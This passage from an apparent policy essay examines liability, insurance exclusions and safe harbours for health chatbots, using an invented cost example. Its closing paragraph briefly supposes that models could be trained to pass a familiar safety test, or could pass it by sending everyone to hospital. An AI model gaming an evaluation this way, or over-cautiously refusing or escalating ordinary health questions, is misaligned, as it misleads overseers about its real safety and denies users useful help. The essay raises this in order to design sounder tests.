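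California requires manufacturers to warn of dangers they could have discovered, which reduces the reward for staying ignorant. But a plaintiff then has to show what tests the company never ran would have found. Companies could also become wary of testing unreleased models, just as Justice Groban feared in *Gilead* that drug makers would become wary of testing backup drugs.

The experience of medical device companies suggests that public information about harm attracts lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices file some problem reports in a database hidden from the public, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that only the public reports predicted litigation. A chatbot company that published its rate of missed emergencies might therefore attract suits that a more secretive competitor avoided. Requiring all developers by law to publish comparable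 results would remove that disadvantage and give users a safety record to consult.

### Insurance exclusions

Insurance can soften the effects of liability or, if the insurer insists on safeguards, reinforce them. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds it to a business's general liability policy no longer has to cover bodily injury arising from the technology. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes a definition that includes any trained model able to create "content or responses", which clearly covers chatbots. InterWest's *Insurers Start Excluding AI Risk in Some Policies* reports that there is a separate form for products liability cover.

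The exclusions are optional, but insurers are "moving very quickly to limit this exposure", according to Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer quoted in Carrier Management (2026). She has seen more insurers file with state regulators to use the forms.

A large developer may be able to pay claims from its own funds, but a start-up often can't. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets and no insurance faced the choices in the example. It could not afford the $8.1 million for both safeguards, and the most it could lose in court is $5 million, so even under full liability it would probably just show the banner. If it then went bankrupt, injured users would sue the model's developer, as Vitek's patients sued DuPont.

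Fenwick compares the exclusions to the history of cyber insurance. Ordinary policies at first covered cyber losses without mentioning them, then insurers excluded those losses and began to sell specialised cover. If AI insurance develops the same way, insurers could ask for a chatbot's test results before they set a premium. A start-up could then save money by proving that its safeguards work, without waiting for a lawsuit. But premiums would have to reflect real differences in safety, and insurers don't yet have many years of chatbot claims to base them on.

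### Safe harbours for tested safeguards

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets a set standard. Utah's HB 452 offers a limited one for mental health chatbots. The design rule works a little like a safe harbour, since a company that adopts every worthwhile safeguard owes nothing. But the company may not learn whether it did enough until a jury decides, whereas a safe harbour could specify the test in advance.

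What happened with implant suppliers is some evidence that such protection can bring companies back. In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, although they did not estimate precisely how much of the recovery the law caused. The Act did not require suppliers to do safety testing, so it is better evidence about keeping products available than about making them safer. A similar law for AI that protected developers who stayed out of their customers' design decisions could discourage them from helping customers add safeguards.

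Full federal review of a medical device gives its maker stronger protection from liability than the lighter review process does. In 2008, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Riegel* that full review blocks many state claims. Galasso and Luo report that litigation over fully reviewed devices then fell relative to litigation over high-risk devices that had gone through the lighter process. A short test that a developer designed for its own chatbot would not justify the same protection.

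In the invented example, a safe harbour could correct the worst effect of full liability. The company would owe nothing for the remaining injuries once an independent test had shown that its escalation worked. Building both safeguards would cost it $8.1 million, while refusing health questions would cost $15 million, so it would keep answering them. The cost to society would be $27.5 million instead of at least $60 million. But the 7.2 people still hurt each year would receive nothing, and the company would have no legal or financial reason to improve further, even if a $2 million upgrade could prevent half of those injuries and $7.2 million of harm.

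A partial safe harbour would do better. Suppose the company had to pay for 45% of the harm from the remaining injuries, or about $6.5 million. Its total cost would be $14.6 million, still slightly less than the cost of refusal. It would buy the $2 million upgrade, which would now save it $3.2 million in damages. Injured users would recover less than half of their losses from the company, and a public fund could pay the rest, much as a federal scheme compensates people for vaccine injuries.

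The protection would also have to apply only to the version that passed, because an update can undo a safeguard. Testers would need to change the questions regularly so that developers could not train their models to pass a familiar test. They would also have to count needless hospital visits and refused questions as well as missed emergencies, or the easiest way for a model to pass would be to tell everyone to go to hospital. Legislators would still have to set the company's share without knowing exactly what it earns from health answers. In the example, any share above about 48% would again make refusing cheaper than answering.
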